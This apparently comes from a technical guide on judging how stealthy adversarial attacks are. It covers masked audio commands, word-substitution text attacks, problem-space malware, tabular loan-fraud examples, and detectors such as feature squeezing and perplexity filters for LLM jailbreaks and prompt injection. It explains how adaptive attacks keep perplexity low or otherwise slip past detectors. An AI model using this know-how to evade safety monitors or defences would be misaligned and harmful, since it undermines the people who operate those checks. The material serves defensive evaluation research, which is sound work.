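A loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible, especially if their frequencies are close. This is called auditory masking, and formats such as MP3 use it to save space by storing masked sounds less precisely. The masking threshold is the level below which an additional sound should be inaudible. Calculating it typically takes five steps.

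1. Divide the recording into short frames, each a fraction of a second long, and measure how much energy each frame has at each frequency.
2. Find the maskers, which are the frequencies that stand out from their neighbours and are loud enough to hear.
3. For each masker, estimate the level that it hides at its own frequency and at those nearby. Masking weakens with distance, but less quickly towards higher frequencies than towards lower ones.
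4. Add up the effects of all the maskers and the threshold in quiet, which is the faintest level that people can hear in silence.
5. Repeat this for every frame, because the threshold changes with the music or speech.

The table shows approximate results for a single tone of 70 decibels at 1,000 hertz, based on a common version of the model.

| Frequency of the added sound | Masking threshold |
|---|---|
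| 845 hertz | 35 decibels |
| 1,000 hertz | 62 decibels |
| 1,170 hertz | 46 decibels |
| 1,375 hertz | 30 decibels |

While a masking tone plays, an added sound of 40 decibels should be inaudible at 1,170 hertz but audible at 845 hertz. Without the tone, people could hear a sound of only a few decibels at these frequencies. An attacker can require the perturbation to stay below the masking threshold, the level at which it would become audible, at every frequency in every frame. Researchers began to design adversarial audio this way in 2018. This rule matches human hearing much better than an L∞ budget, which allows the same change in a silent pause as in a loud chorus.

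The threshold is only a model of an average listener. It also depends on the playback volume, which the attacker has to guess. If someone turns up a quiet recording, sounds that were too faint to hear even in silence may become audible. Headphones and loudspeakers change the balance between frequencies, so a masker may be weaker when played than it was in the file.

Loudspeaker distortion can also make the attack fail. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* notes that this happened to an attack by Carlini and Wagner when it was played through the air. A perturbation strong enough to survive the distortion may exceed the masking threshold, much as printing forces an attacker to use a stronger pattern. If the attacker would play the audio through the air, a listening test should therefore use the version that works that way.

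The test should also reflect what listeners can compare the recording with. Someone who hears a familiar song may remember how it normally sounds, while someone who hears an unfamiliar voicemail can only judge whether it sounds odd. In both cases, asking listeners to find the hidden command is too lenient a test of the attack, because they may make out no words and still think the recording is badly distorted.

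### What the device can do

When a voice assistant confirms a command aloud, it exposes even an ultrasonic command that nobody heard. The Gradient argues that voice assistants, unlike self-driving cars, can easily take ten extra seconds to confirm a command.

A device's confirmation of a command helps only if someone is there to hear it and can still stop or undo the action. Carlini and colleagues found that attackers would struggle to cancel out a warning beep, but expected people to get used to beeps and ignore them. If the device waits for the owner to say "yes", an attacker can supply a hidden "yes" as well. Evaluators should therefore include the device's response in the test and measure how often people stop the action, not just whether they heard the command.

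Filters can help too, but their position matters. Phones usually filter out high frequencies after the microphone. *DolphinAtack* explains that this is too late for ultrasound, because the microphone has already converted it to audible frequencies. A microphone that doesn't respond to ultrasound would prevent this. For masked changes, a recognition program could calculate the masking threshold and discard everything below it, which would force attackers to make louder changes that people are more likely to hear.

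Carlini and colleagues tested a cruder filter for obfuscated speech, which deletes a random part of the recording. Deleting 8% reduced the share of obfuscated sentences that Google's program transcribed correctly from 41.7% to 26.6%, while accuracy on normal speech fell by about 1%. Deleting 20% reduced the share to 7.5% but lowered accuracy on normal speech by about 14%, which is probably too much for a voice assistant.

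### Applying older results to current systems

The success rates for signs, glasses and hidden commands date from 2016 to 2018 and are weak evidence about systems on sale today. Sphinx relied on an older statistical method, and Carlini and colleagues noted in 2016 that many newer programs used neural networks. *Accessorize in the Dark* (Cohen and Sharif, 2023) points out that face recognition systems for access control often use near-infrared light, which people can't see. A pattern that looks striking to a guard may be faint to a near-infrared camera, or the reverse, so results for ordinary colour cameras don't apply to near-infrared ones.

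Tests with people apply only to the particular frames and recordings used. Human sight and hearing haven't changed since 2016, but an attacker who faces a new model has to design new frames or recordings, which may be easier or harder to notice. An evaluator who wants to cite an old listening test should first check that the same recording still works on the current device.

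## Text, programs and records that must keep their meaning or function

A red value in a photograph can change from 120 to 121 without any visible effect, but text and programs cannot be changed by such small amounts. A reader can see every changed letter, except in attacks that use invisible characters, which need separate tests. One wrong byte can stop a program from running.

A reader may accept an altered text because it still makes sense, even if comparing it with the original would reveal the change. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a review that tells people to skip a film. Changing "film" to "films" made BERT, a language model trained to classify reviews, label it positive. The extra letter looks like a typo at worst, and the review still gives the same advice. A stealth requirement for inputs like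 these has to state what must stay the same, such as the advice in a review.

### Four requirements for text

Morris and colleagues distinguish four requirements. They illustrate them with altered versions of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Requirement | Version that violates it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | Ask people whether the change preserves the meaning |
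| Grammar | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? | Count errors before and after with a grammar checker |
| Edit distance | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? | Count the changed characters |
| Natural style | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? | Mix altered and original texts and ask which are altered |

Edit distance is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. It is the easiest of the four to calculate but a poor guide to the others. Replacing one letter turns "the treatment is now safe" into "the treatment is not safe", while a good paraphrase can change most of the characters and keep the meaning.

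Few attackers have to meet all four requirements. A plagiarist trying to evade a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, but someone who distributes pirated PDFs only has to keep the content, because the readers are complicit, like the viewers of the boxing match. The required style also depends on the setting, since a sentence that looks normal in a child's homework may look odd in an academic paper.

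An edit that preserves a text's meaning usually preserves its correct label too. An exception is a classifier that distinguishes modern English from Shakespeare's. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label, so a model that changes its prediction has not made a mistake.

The wording of the question also affects people's answers. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two sentences "similar" if they share most of their words, even when they mean different things. A better question is whether the change preserves the meaning.

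### Stricter limits and fewer successes

Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms until the classifier misclassifies the text. They randomly picked 100 successful examples from each attack on each data set, and collected ten ratings of each example through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below the 4 ("agree") that the researchers consider necessary. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original in 50% of TextFooler's cases and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

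The style test used only TextFooler and short film reviews. Participants called the text computer-altered in 570 of 1,000 judgements of altered reviews and in 186 of 1,000 judgements of originals. The inspector's advantage, which is the difference between these two rates, was 38 percentage points.

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. The attack compares texts through embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to words or sentences so that similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. TextFooler had accepted replacement words with a similarity as low as 0.5. After asking people about word pairs and about sentences altered under different limits, the researchers raised the minimum to 0.9 for words and set it at 0.98 for sentences. They also rejected every change in which the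 grammar checker found a new error.

| Data set | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Participants' accuracy at picking out the altered reviews also fell, from 69.2% to 58.8%. If half of the reviews were altered, as in the first test, 58.8% accuracy is an advantage of about 18 points. The few attacks that still worked were therefore less conspicuous, but people could still detect some of them.

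The limit on word similarity accounted for most of the drop in the success rate. On IMDB, removing that limit alone brought the rate back up to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% for removing the sentence limit and 15.0% for removing the grammar check.

Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to attacks of this kind when they must preserve meaning and grammar. But this result depends on a crude filter. An average rating of 4.06 can include many texts that people rated below 4, and a similarity limit probably rejects some swaps that any reader would accept. The 13.9% is what one search algorithm achieved within these limits, and a person rewriting the review by hand might do much better.

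Published success rates are also hard to compare because these limits affect them so much. The TextFooler paper reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but this was because TextFooler accepted worse synonyms. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same strict limits, GeneticAttack's success rate was slightly higher (12.0% against 10.6% on the short reviews), although it needed over 160 times as many queries.

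### What 378 readers noticed

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested how 378 people perceived text altered by nine published word-substitution attacks. The texts were film and business reviews of at most 50 words, and every altered review had fooled a classifier. In the main part of the questionnaire, each participant saw five altered and five original reviews, one at a time and never both versions of the same review. Participants judged whether each review was positive or negative, and whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. The table covers five of the nine attacks.

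| Text | Flagged as computer-altered | Given the correct sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 21.4% | 88.8% |
| FGA | 46.5% | 84.2% |
| BAE | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| TextFooler | 61.5% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 65.5% | 74.8% |
| PSO | 68.5% | 63.5% |
| All nine attacks | 60.3% | 71.9% |

The overall advantage is 39 points, almost the same as in the 2020 test of TextFooler. With about 1,890 judgements of each kind, the margin of error is at least about 3 points.

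BAE was the second least suspicious of the nine attacks, but participants agreed with the original sentiment of its reviews only slightly more often than chance. BAE had probably changed the meaning of many reviews, so a classifier that calls a formerly positive review negative may be right. Counting such cases as successes inflates the attack success rate.

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants put 28% of the altered reviews in a different class from the original. Since they also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered reviews, the attacks account for about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

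Participants were much more suspicious of text that didn't make sense. They flagged 86.8% of the altered reviews whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear", which was not far above the rate for originals. An attack that produces clear sentences might therefore attract little suspicion.

The findings on grammar are less reliable. The paper reports that people suspected altered texts with grammar errors less often than those without (44.6% against 73.0%) and concludes that errors don't explain suspicion. But the question was whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant no errors, and the researchers may have read the answers the wrong way round. If so, the figures suggest that grammar errors do make people suspicious. A misreading would explain why an attack called BERT-Attack seems to have the fewest texts with errors (23.7%), although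 participants who could see the originals said that it added errors more often than any other attack (55.4%).

Participants knew that a program might have replaced words, so an unsuspecting reader would probably notice less. Longer documents may also hide changes better, and an attack may alter only a small part of them. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested language models that review research papers, and its character-level attacks had modification rates below 1%.

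*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes a newer kind of attack, in which language models write the adversarial text themselves, and reports that this text read naturally and fooled GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. The results from 2020 and 2023 show that word substitution often produced poor text, but they are weak evidence about the quality of text from a capable language model.

### Language models as judges of naturalness

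Researchers now often ask a language model to rate altered texts because this is much cheaper than recruiting readers. The score depends heavily on the instructions. *SilentStriker* (2025), which attacks a model's stored weights rather than its inputs, tells the judge to be "as generous as possible" when rating the damaged model's output. Under its scoring rules, even a meaningless sentence can get 60 to 80 points out of 100. *SentAttack* (2026) asks for a fluency score and tells the judge to ignore whether the text is an attack. This is a reasonable way to measure fluency, but a fluent sentence can still look out of place to an inspector.

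Some judge models score poor text too highly even without such instructions. In *YESciEval* (2025), the small model Llama 8B did this with texts that the researchers had deliberately filled with broken English. A text written to fool one language model may also fool the judge, and *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found no family of judge models that withstood all the attacks it tested.

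Using several judges doesn't solve the problem if they share the same blind spots. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 judge models with human raters on texts in eight languages. On subjective criteria, the models agreed with one another as much as the human raters did, but their agreement with the raters was only 58% to 66% as high as the raters' agreement with one another. The texts were not adversarial, and agreement might be higher or lower on texts that are.

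*Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) comes closest to testing stealth. It describes a judge model that rated how natural program code looked after an attack had renamed parts of it. The judge gave the same score as human raters in 65% of cases and was within one point in 95%. This agreement may be adequate for comparing attacks on average, but much less so for deciding whether a particular program would pass as natural.

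Agreement between human raters can also be mistaken for quality, but raters can agree that a text is bad. In *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), three people checked 300 pairs of original and rewritten texts. The paper treats their Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, a measure of agreement beyond chance, as confirmation that at least 92% of the rewrites were fluent and on topic. To support that claim, it would need to report the ratings themselves.

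Two recent studies separate the requirements more carefully. *Q-FAKER* (2025) asked four people separate questions about a text's label, its meaning and whether it seemed to be written by a human without manipulation. In *perturber* (2026), a language model judged meaning in 313 pairs. The paper also reports edit distance, because a judge can easily approve a pair in which almost nothing has changed. By contrast, the ten volunteers in *LBA* (2026) only labelled the sentiment of altered reviews, which tests whether the sentiment survived but not whether the text looked normal.

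An evaluator can use a language model in place of human readers if they give it altered and clean texts in random order, ask it the question the real inspector would face, and compare a sample of its answers with people's answers.

### From a feature vector to a working program

Malware detectors usually convert each file into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. DREBIN, a detector for Android apps, marks each component on a list, such as a permission or a web address, with a 1 if the app contains it and a 0 if it doesn't. An attacker can change any 0 to a 1 in the vector, but must then build an app that produces the new vector and still works.

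Suppose a detector adds up the weights of an app's components and flags the app if the total is above 0. A malicious app scores 2.0. Adding a component with a weight of −2.5 would lower the score to −0.5, and the app would pass. But that component only works with two others, which have weights of 0.4 and 0.3. Adding all three gives a score of 0.2, so the detector still flags the app.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, use the term side-effect features for the extra changes to a program's feature vector that come with an intended change. If x is the original vector, δ the intended change and η the side effects, the modified program's vector is x + δ + η. The attacker often can't calculate η in advance, and it may help or hinder the attack. A test that alters only the vector can therefore count attacks that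 nobody could carry out.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that an attack on real objects has to satisfy:

1. Available transformations are the changes that the attacker can make. A malware author might only add code, because removing some could break the program.
2. Preserved semantics means that the altered program still does what the attacker needs. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the researchers define this through a set of tests on which both versions must give the same results. A weak set proves little. An app that starts without crashing may still have lost its malicious function.
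3. Plausibility means that the object looks real to a person who inspects it. Studies differ greatly in how they test this. In one attack on PDF files, the files only had to open, whereas researchers who disguised the authorship of source code surveyed developers.
4. Robustness to preprocessing means that the attack survives routine cleaning, such as the removal of code that never runs.

The formal definition of the fourth constraint requires that cleaning leave the altered object unchanged. This is stricter than an attacker needs, because an attack may work just as well after cleaning changes the file, for example by replacing tabs with spaces. Evaluators can check this by cleaning the input and running the model again.

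*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of programs that detect AI-written text, found that simple preprocessing reverses changes to single characters but can't undo synonym substitution. A character change may therefore fail before anyone sees it, while a clumsy synonym gets through preprocessing and makes a reader suspicious. Perplexity filters, which measure how improbable a text is according to a language model, are a separate check.

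Code that still works can also look implausible. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 rewrote programs to hide their authors' style, and human evaluators noticed that it tended to delete the comments. Deleting comments doesn't change what a program does, but a colleague who knew the original might well ask why they were missing.

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack on a dataset of about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. They produced an evasive version of every malicious app that the detector had caught, but this 100% success rate excludes apps on which their tool crashed. They attribute the crashes to bugs in a research prototype. That is a fair reason to exclude those apps when studying the detector's weaknesses, but an estimate of how often a real attacker would succeed should count them as failures.

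The evidence that the altered apps look plausible is mostly indirect. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that they look realistic because the added parts come from real apps. They also checked that the altered apps installed and started, and that statistics describing them mostly stayed within the range of harmless apps. They don't report testing whether analysts could pick out the altered apps, so it is unknown how often a person would detect them.

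The number of changed features is a poor perturbation budget for malware, because extra changes take the attacker little effort and no person inspects the feature vector. In the experiment, a hardened version of DREBIN forced the attacker to change more features, which its designers had counted as greater robustness. Pierazzi and colleagues still evaded it whenever their tool ran without error, usually in under two minutes per app.

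### Fields that depend on one another

Tables and records of network traffic look easier to alter because they already consist of numbers, but the numbers have to describe something possible. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) lists constraints from earlier work that an evaluation should state:

- Some fields are fixed for the attacker. A loan applicant can't edit the credit agency's records, and someone attacking a web server has to use a port on which it listens.
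- Each field has a type and a valid range. A number of children must be whole, and a port number can't exceed 65,535.
- Fields depend on one another. A person aged 25 can't have 20 years of work experience.

A traffic detector might receive a summary of each connection listing its packet count, total bytes and average packet size. Suppose the attacker's connection has 10 packets and 8,000 bytes, so the average is 800. Lowering only the average to 791 gives a record that no connection could produce. Sending one more packet of 700 bytes lowers the average to about 791, but it also raises the packet count to 11 and the total to 8,700 bytes. The detector may react to these side effects. The attacker also has to check that the extra packet doesn't disrupt the connection.

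A program can check many of these rules and reject an impossible record before it reaches the model. A record that follows the rules may still look suspicious, depending on who reads it.

### A loan application

A 40-year-old loan applicant, for example, might want to mislead the bank's model. The applicant earns €3,000 a month and pays €600 of it towards existing debts. The table scales each field from 0 to 1 so that changes are comparable, with 1 representing an income of €10,000, 10 dependants or 10 years with a phone company.

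| Field | True value | Altered value | Change on the scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of income spent on debt | 0.200 | 0.195 | 0.005 | Impossible, since €600 is 20% of €3,000 |
| Dependants | 2 | 2.1 | 0.01 | Impossible, since people come in whole numbers |
| Monthly income | €3,000 | €3,300 | 0.03 | Possible, but the payslip says €3,000 |
| Years with phone company | 1 | 9 | 0.8 | Possible, and nobody checks |

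An L∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, would allow the first three changes and rule out the fourth. The fourth is the only one likely to get past the bank, though it helps the applicant only if the model uses that field. Raising the income would also require lowering the debt share to about 0.18 to keep the two fields consistent.

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, propose a measure that accounts for the bank employee's attention. They multiply the change r in each field j by a weight v, which is high if an expert would look closely at that field:

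d(r) = √( Σ (vⱼ × rⱼ)² )

If income has a weight of 0.8 and years with the phone company a weight of 0.02, the income change counts as 0.024 and the phone change as only 0.016, although the phone change is more than 25 times as large before weighting.

The LowProFool attack looks for a change that causes a wrong decision and has a small weighted size. It was compared on four credit datasets with DeepFool, an attack from image research that looks for the smallest unweighted change.

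| Data set | Success: LowProFool | Success: DeepFool | Unweighted size: LowProFool / DeepFool | Weighted size: LowProFool / DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94.0% | 100% | 0.344 / 0.210 | 0.039 / 0.076 |
| Default Credit Card | 85.6% | 99.6% | 0.061 / 0.023 | 0.002 / 0.005 |
| Australian Credit | 96.8% | 100% | 0.710 / 0.500 | 0.210 / 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 94.4% | 99.6% | 0.124 / 0.107 | 0.014 / 0.024 |

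LowProFool made larger changes on every data set, but put more of them in fields with low weights. A model can therefore be sensitive to low-weight fields. The result doesn't show that an expert would miss the changes, because LowProFool minimises the measure used to score it.

Ballet and colleagues set each weight according to how strongly the field correlates with the outcome in the data, and they also didn't ask any experts. A bank employee may instead check whatever is easy to verify, or notice an absurd value in a field that hardly matters. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* points out that researchers had not checked any of the proposed measures for tables against human judgement. *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) rejects the idea that attackers should change only the less important fields, and notes that for most tables it would take an expert in the subject to judge whether a change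 is imperceptible.

The altered records may have been impossible. The researchers dropped categorical fields with no natural order, treated whole numbers as continuous and limited each value only to the range found in the data. Their method could therefore produce an applicant with 2.1 dependants, or a debt share that doesn't match the income. An evaluator should check the altered records against the bank's rules and count only valid ones as successes.

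A valid record can still expose the attack when someone sees it with the model's decision. Ballet and colleagues want the application to remain credible given that decision, but LowProFool mostly leaves the important fields alone. If the model approves a loan for someone whose income is plainly too low, a reviewer may reverse the decision without suspecting that the number of years with the phone company is false. A test with loan officers should therefore show them the complete application and the model's decision, and include unaltered applications that the model got wrong. It should record how often they reverse the approval and how often they suspect a false entry, because either would stop the applicant from getting the money.

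## Testing against automatic detectors

Loan officers have time to review only some applications, but a detector, a program that looks for signs of an attack, can check every application before the model acts on it. People and programs notice different things, so a test with human viewers is weak evidence about whether an attack would get past a detector.

### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors score each input and flag it if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more adversarial inputs but also flags more clean ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. If a detector guesses at random, the two rates are always equal, so the curve is a straight diagonal and the inspector's advantage is zero.

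Papers often reduce the curve to the area under it, the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that scores inputs at random has an AUC of 0.5.

Two detectors with the same AUC can differ greatly in practice. Suppose detector A scores half of the adversarial inputs higher than any clean input but can't distinguish the other half from clean inputs. Detector B scores half of the clean inputs lower than any adversarial input but can't distinguish the other half from adversarial inputs. Both have an AUC of 0.75. At a false alarm rate of 1%, however, A catches about 50% of the adversarial inputs and B only 2%. The detection rate at a false alarm rate the operator could accept is therefore more useful to report than AUC. That false alarm rate may have to be very low if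 attacks are rare.

### Simplifying the picture

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) describes a detector that compares a classifier's output before and after simplifying the picture. People and good classifiers can still recognise a cat in a picture with fewer colours or a slight blur, but a perturbation often depends on fine details that the simplification removes.

1. Run the classifier on the picture and record the probability it gives to each class.
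2. Make simplified copies. One copy has fewer shades of each colour. In another, the median of the neighbouring values replaces each pixel value. A third averages similar patches from a larger area of the picture.
3. Run the classifier on each copy.
4. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities. The total is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the classifier goes from complete certainty about one class to complete certainty about another.
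5. Take the highest total as the picture's score, and flag the picture if the score is above the threshold.

Suppose an attacker raises a pixel in a black-and-white picture from 0.1 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the simplified copy has only two shades, the change disappears because every value below 0.5 becomes 0. The median filter works better against a few extreme changes, since it darkens a single white pixel among dark neighbours.

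The table shows an invented example with three classes.

| Picture | Cat / dog / other, before | Cat / dog / other, after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 0.90 / 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.85 / 0.12 / 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Cat altered to look like a dog to the classifier | 0.02 / 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.80 / 0.17 / 0.03 | 1.60 |

For the small colour images of CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used a threshold of 1.14, so the detector would flag only the altered cat. They chose each threshold so that no more than 5% of a set of clean pictures exceeded it, and then measured both rates on other pictures. The adversarial inputs came from up to eleven attacks whose designers had not taken the detector into account. They also tried stricter thresholds when comparing their detector with another one.

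| Pictures | Adversarial pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | Inspector's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.2% | 4.0% | 94 points |
| Handwritten digits, stricter threshold | 78.8% | 0.4% | 78 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 4.9% | 80 points |
| CIFAR-10, stricter threshold | 61.9% | 1.3% | 61 points |
| ImageNet photographs | 85.9% | 8.3% | 78 points |

The detector flagged 8.3% of clean ImageNet photographs, although its threshold was meant to keep false alarms below 5%. An evaluator who measured false alarms on the pictures used to set the threshold would have missed this.

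Detection rates also differed widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged every successful input from the L2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, but only 21% of those from the fast gradient sign method, an older and simpler attack. The older attack's perturbations were two to three times as large, measured by the L2 norm. Xu and colleagues suspect that their simplifications are better at undoing small perturbations than large ones. If so, an attacker who shrinks a perturbation so that people are less likely to notice it could make this detector more likely to flag it.

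### Perplexity

Many detectors for text flag whatever a language model finds improbable, using perplexity as the score. The model processes the text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimates the probability of each token from those before it. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula for a text of n tokens w₁ to wₙ:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

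A perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. For a text of four tokens, the formula multiplies the four probabilities, divides 1 by the product, and takes the fourth root of the result.

| Text | Probabilities of the four tokens | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.004 | 4 |
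| Random-looking | 0.001, 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.0002 | 0.00000000000001 | 3,162 |

A language model assigns high probability to most tokens in a fluent sentence and low probability to almost every token in a random-looking string. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) explains that attacks on language models typically produce gibberish unless constrained, which makes them easy to detect with the paper's perplexity filter.

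A long text can hide a short string from such a filter. If 20 tokens with a perplexity of 3,162 are surrounded by 180 tokens with a perplexity of 4, the whole text has a perplexity of only about 7.8. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* therefore also tests a windowed filter, which calculates perplexity separately for short stretches of text. A window that falls entirely within the string would still have a perplexity of 3,162.

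Perplexity is a poor measure of whether people would notice a change. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports these values from GPT-2, an early language model:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1044.97 |

The typo preserves the meaning but raises the perplexity far more than replacing "good" with its opposite does. Ordinary text can also have high perplexity, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a filter may flag code, web addresses and mathematics. In its tests, the filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable strings, but poorly against attacks in readable language.

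*PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports a similar failure with malicious texts that an attacker adds to a database that a language model consults. GPT-4 wrote part of each text, and the detector could catch most of them only by also flagging a large share of the clean texts. The result is plausible, but the paper names cl100k_base as the model that calculated the perplexities. That is a tokenizer, which splits text but doesn't assign probabilities, so it is unclear how the researchers got their scores.

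A claim that an attack evades a perplexity filter also depends on the threshold. *Someone Hid It* (2026) describes altering documents to mislead a search system that uses a language model. The changes raised the perplexity of every document, but most stayed below the 100 highest values in collections of around 50,000, and none exceeded the maximum. The paper concludes that perplexity detection is ineffective against the attack. However, flagging the top 100 documents gives a false alarm rate of only 0.2%. A threshold with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 2,500 clean documents and might catch many more of the altered ones. An inspector with the earlier version of a document could also notice the rise in perplexity.

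*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets a clearer standard by capping the false alarm rate at 5%. It also reports a separate test with people, because they may notice stock phrases even when those are fluent. Sixteen annotators who knew the possible attacks flagged 95% to 100% of the answers containing such phrases, compared with 12% of unaltered answers.

### Why tests need adaptive attacks

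Once a detector is in place, an attacker has to fool the model and keep the detector's score below the threshold. If s is the score and τ the threshold, the standard problem becomes:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and s(x + δ) ≤ τ

An adaptive attack takes the last condition into account. An attack that ignores it may still meet it by luck, but its results are a poor estimate of what an informed attacker could do. A test with ready-made attacks measures detection only for attackers who don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it.

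The condition can make an attack harder without making it impossible. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, attacks that also aimed for low perplexity almost always passed the whole-text filter, but only 20% passed the windowed filter. When the researchers gave low perplexity more weight, the attacks stopped working. These results are from 2023, and the readable attacks in the Gemini tests show that attackers don't have to start from gibberish.

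*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found the feature squeezing detector ineffective against an attacker who took it into account. Xu and colleagues give the attack's success rate as 100%. They repeated the test on handwritten digits with a different classifier and a much lower threshold. The attack then succeeded in 68% of cases when any wrong label would do, and in 44% or 24% when the attacker wanted a particular one.

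Xu and colleagues objected that many of the resulting pictures were unrecognisable or obviously suspicious. When they limited each change to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the success rate fell to 1% or less. But they seem to have applied the limit by trimming finished perturbations, and an attack designed for that limit might have done better. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later reported that stronger attacks got past the detector with little visible distortion.

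Xu and colleagues also varied the detector's settings at random. This reduced the untargeted attack's success rate from 68% to 17%, but an attacker who prepared for three possible settings raised it back to about 47%, with even larger changes to the pictures. A defence that includes randomness therefore needs to be tested against an attacker who expects it.

The same thing has happened to many other defences. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors they examined. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 defences for language models, with attack success rates above 90% against most of them.

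Carlini and Wagner recommend testing against attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- An attacker who doesn't know that the detector exists. If the detector fails here, there is no need for a harder test.
- An attacker who knows everything about the detector, including its internal parameters. This is the test for the worst case.
- An attacker who knows the type of detector and how its developers trained it, but not its parameters or exact training data. This test is most informative if the detector stopped the uninformed attacker but not the fully informed one.

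To judge whether an attack is stealthy, an evaluator also has to consider how the defender could respond. An attack designed to evade one detector may fail after the operator retrains that detector on examples of the attack. The evaluator should therefore report whether the attacker adapted the attack to the detector, the defender adapted the detector to the attack, or neither.

### Detecting an attack or classifying it correctly

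Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that works for a perturbation budget of ε can be turned into a classifier that works for ε/2, if computing time doesn't matter. Flagging an altered picture is therefore more closely related to recognising what it originally showed than one might expect, although flagging seems much easier.

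In the proof, a detector succeeds only if it accepts and correctly labels each clean picture x, and either flags or correctly labels every altered version within ε of x. The new classifier uses such a detector to handle an input z in two steps.

1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts z, return its label.
2. If it flags z, search all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.

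Suppose an attacker has moved a clean picture x by at most ε/2 to produce z. The search in the second step always finds an input that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts x, which is within ε/2 of z. If the search finds a different input first, that input is at most ε/2 from z and therefore at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. Within ε of x, every input that the detector accepts has the correct label, so the classifier's answer is correct.

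For example, a detector that works on 90% of pictures with a budget of 8/255 implies a classifier that is right on at least 90% with a budget of 4/255. The classifier would be far too slow to use, but an evaluator can compare its implied accuracy with that of the best known classifiers. If the implied accuracy is much higher, the researchers have either made a breakthrough in classification or overestimated their detector.

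Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers more robust than the best known at the time. A CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and colleagues had a claimed accuracy of 75% with an L2 budget of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier achieved 30%. The results claimed for feature squeezing, also among the 12, implied an accuracy of at least 67% on ImageNet, compared with 54% for the best classifier. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

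Many papers don't report accuracy in the form the check requires. For these, Tramèr calculates a cautious lower bound by subtracting the false alarm rate, the share of attacks missed and the ordinary error rate from 100%. Another CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which leaves 56%. The best classifier achieved 10% at half the budget. Anyone using the check today should look up the current best classifier instead of relying on these figures.

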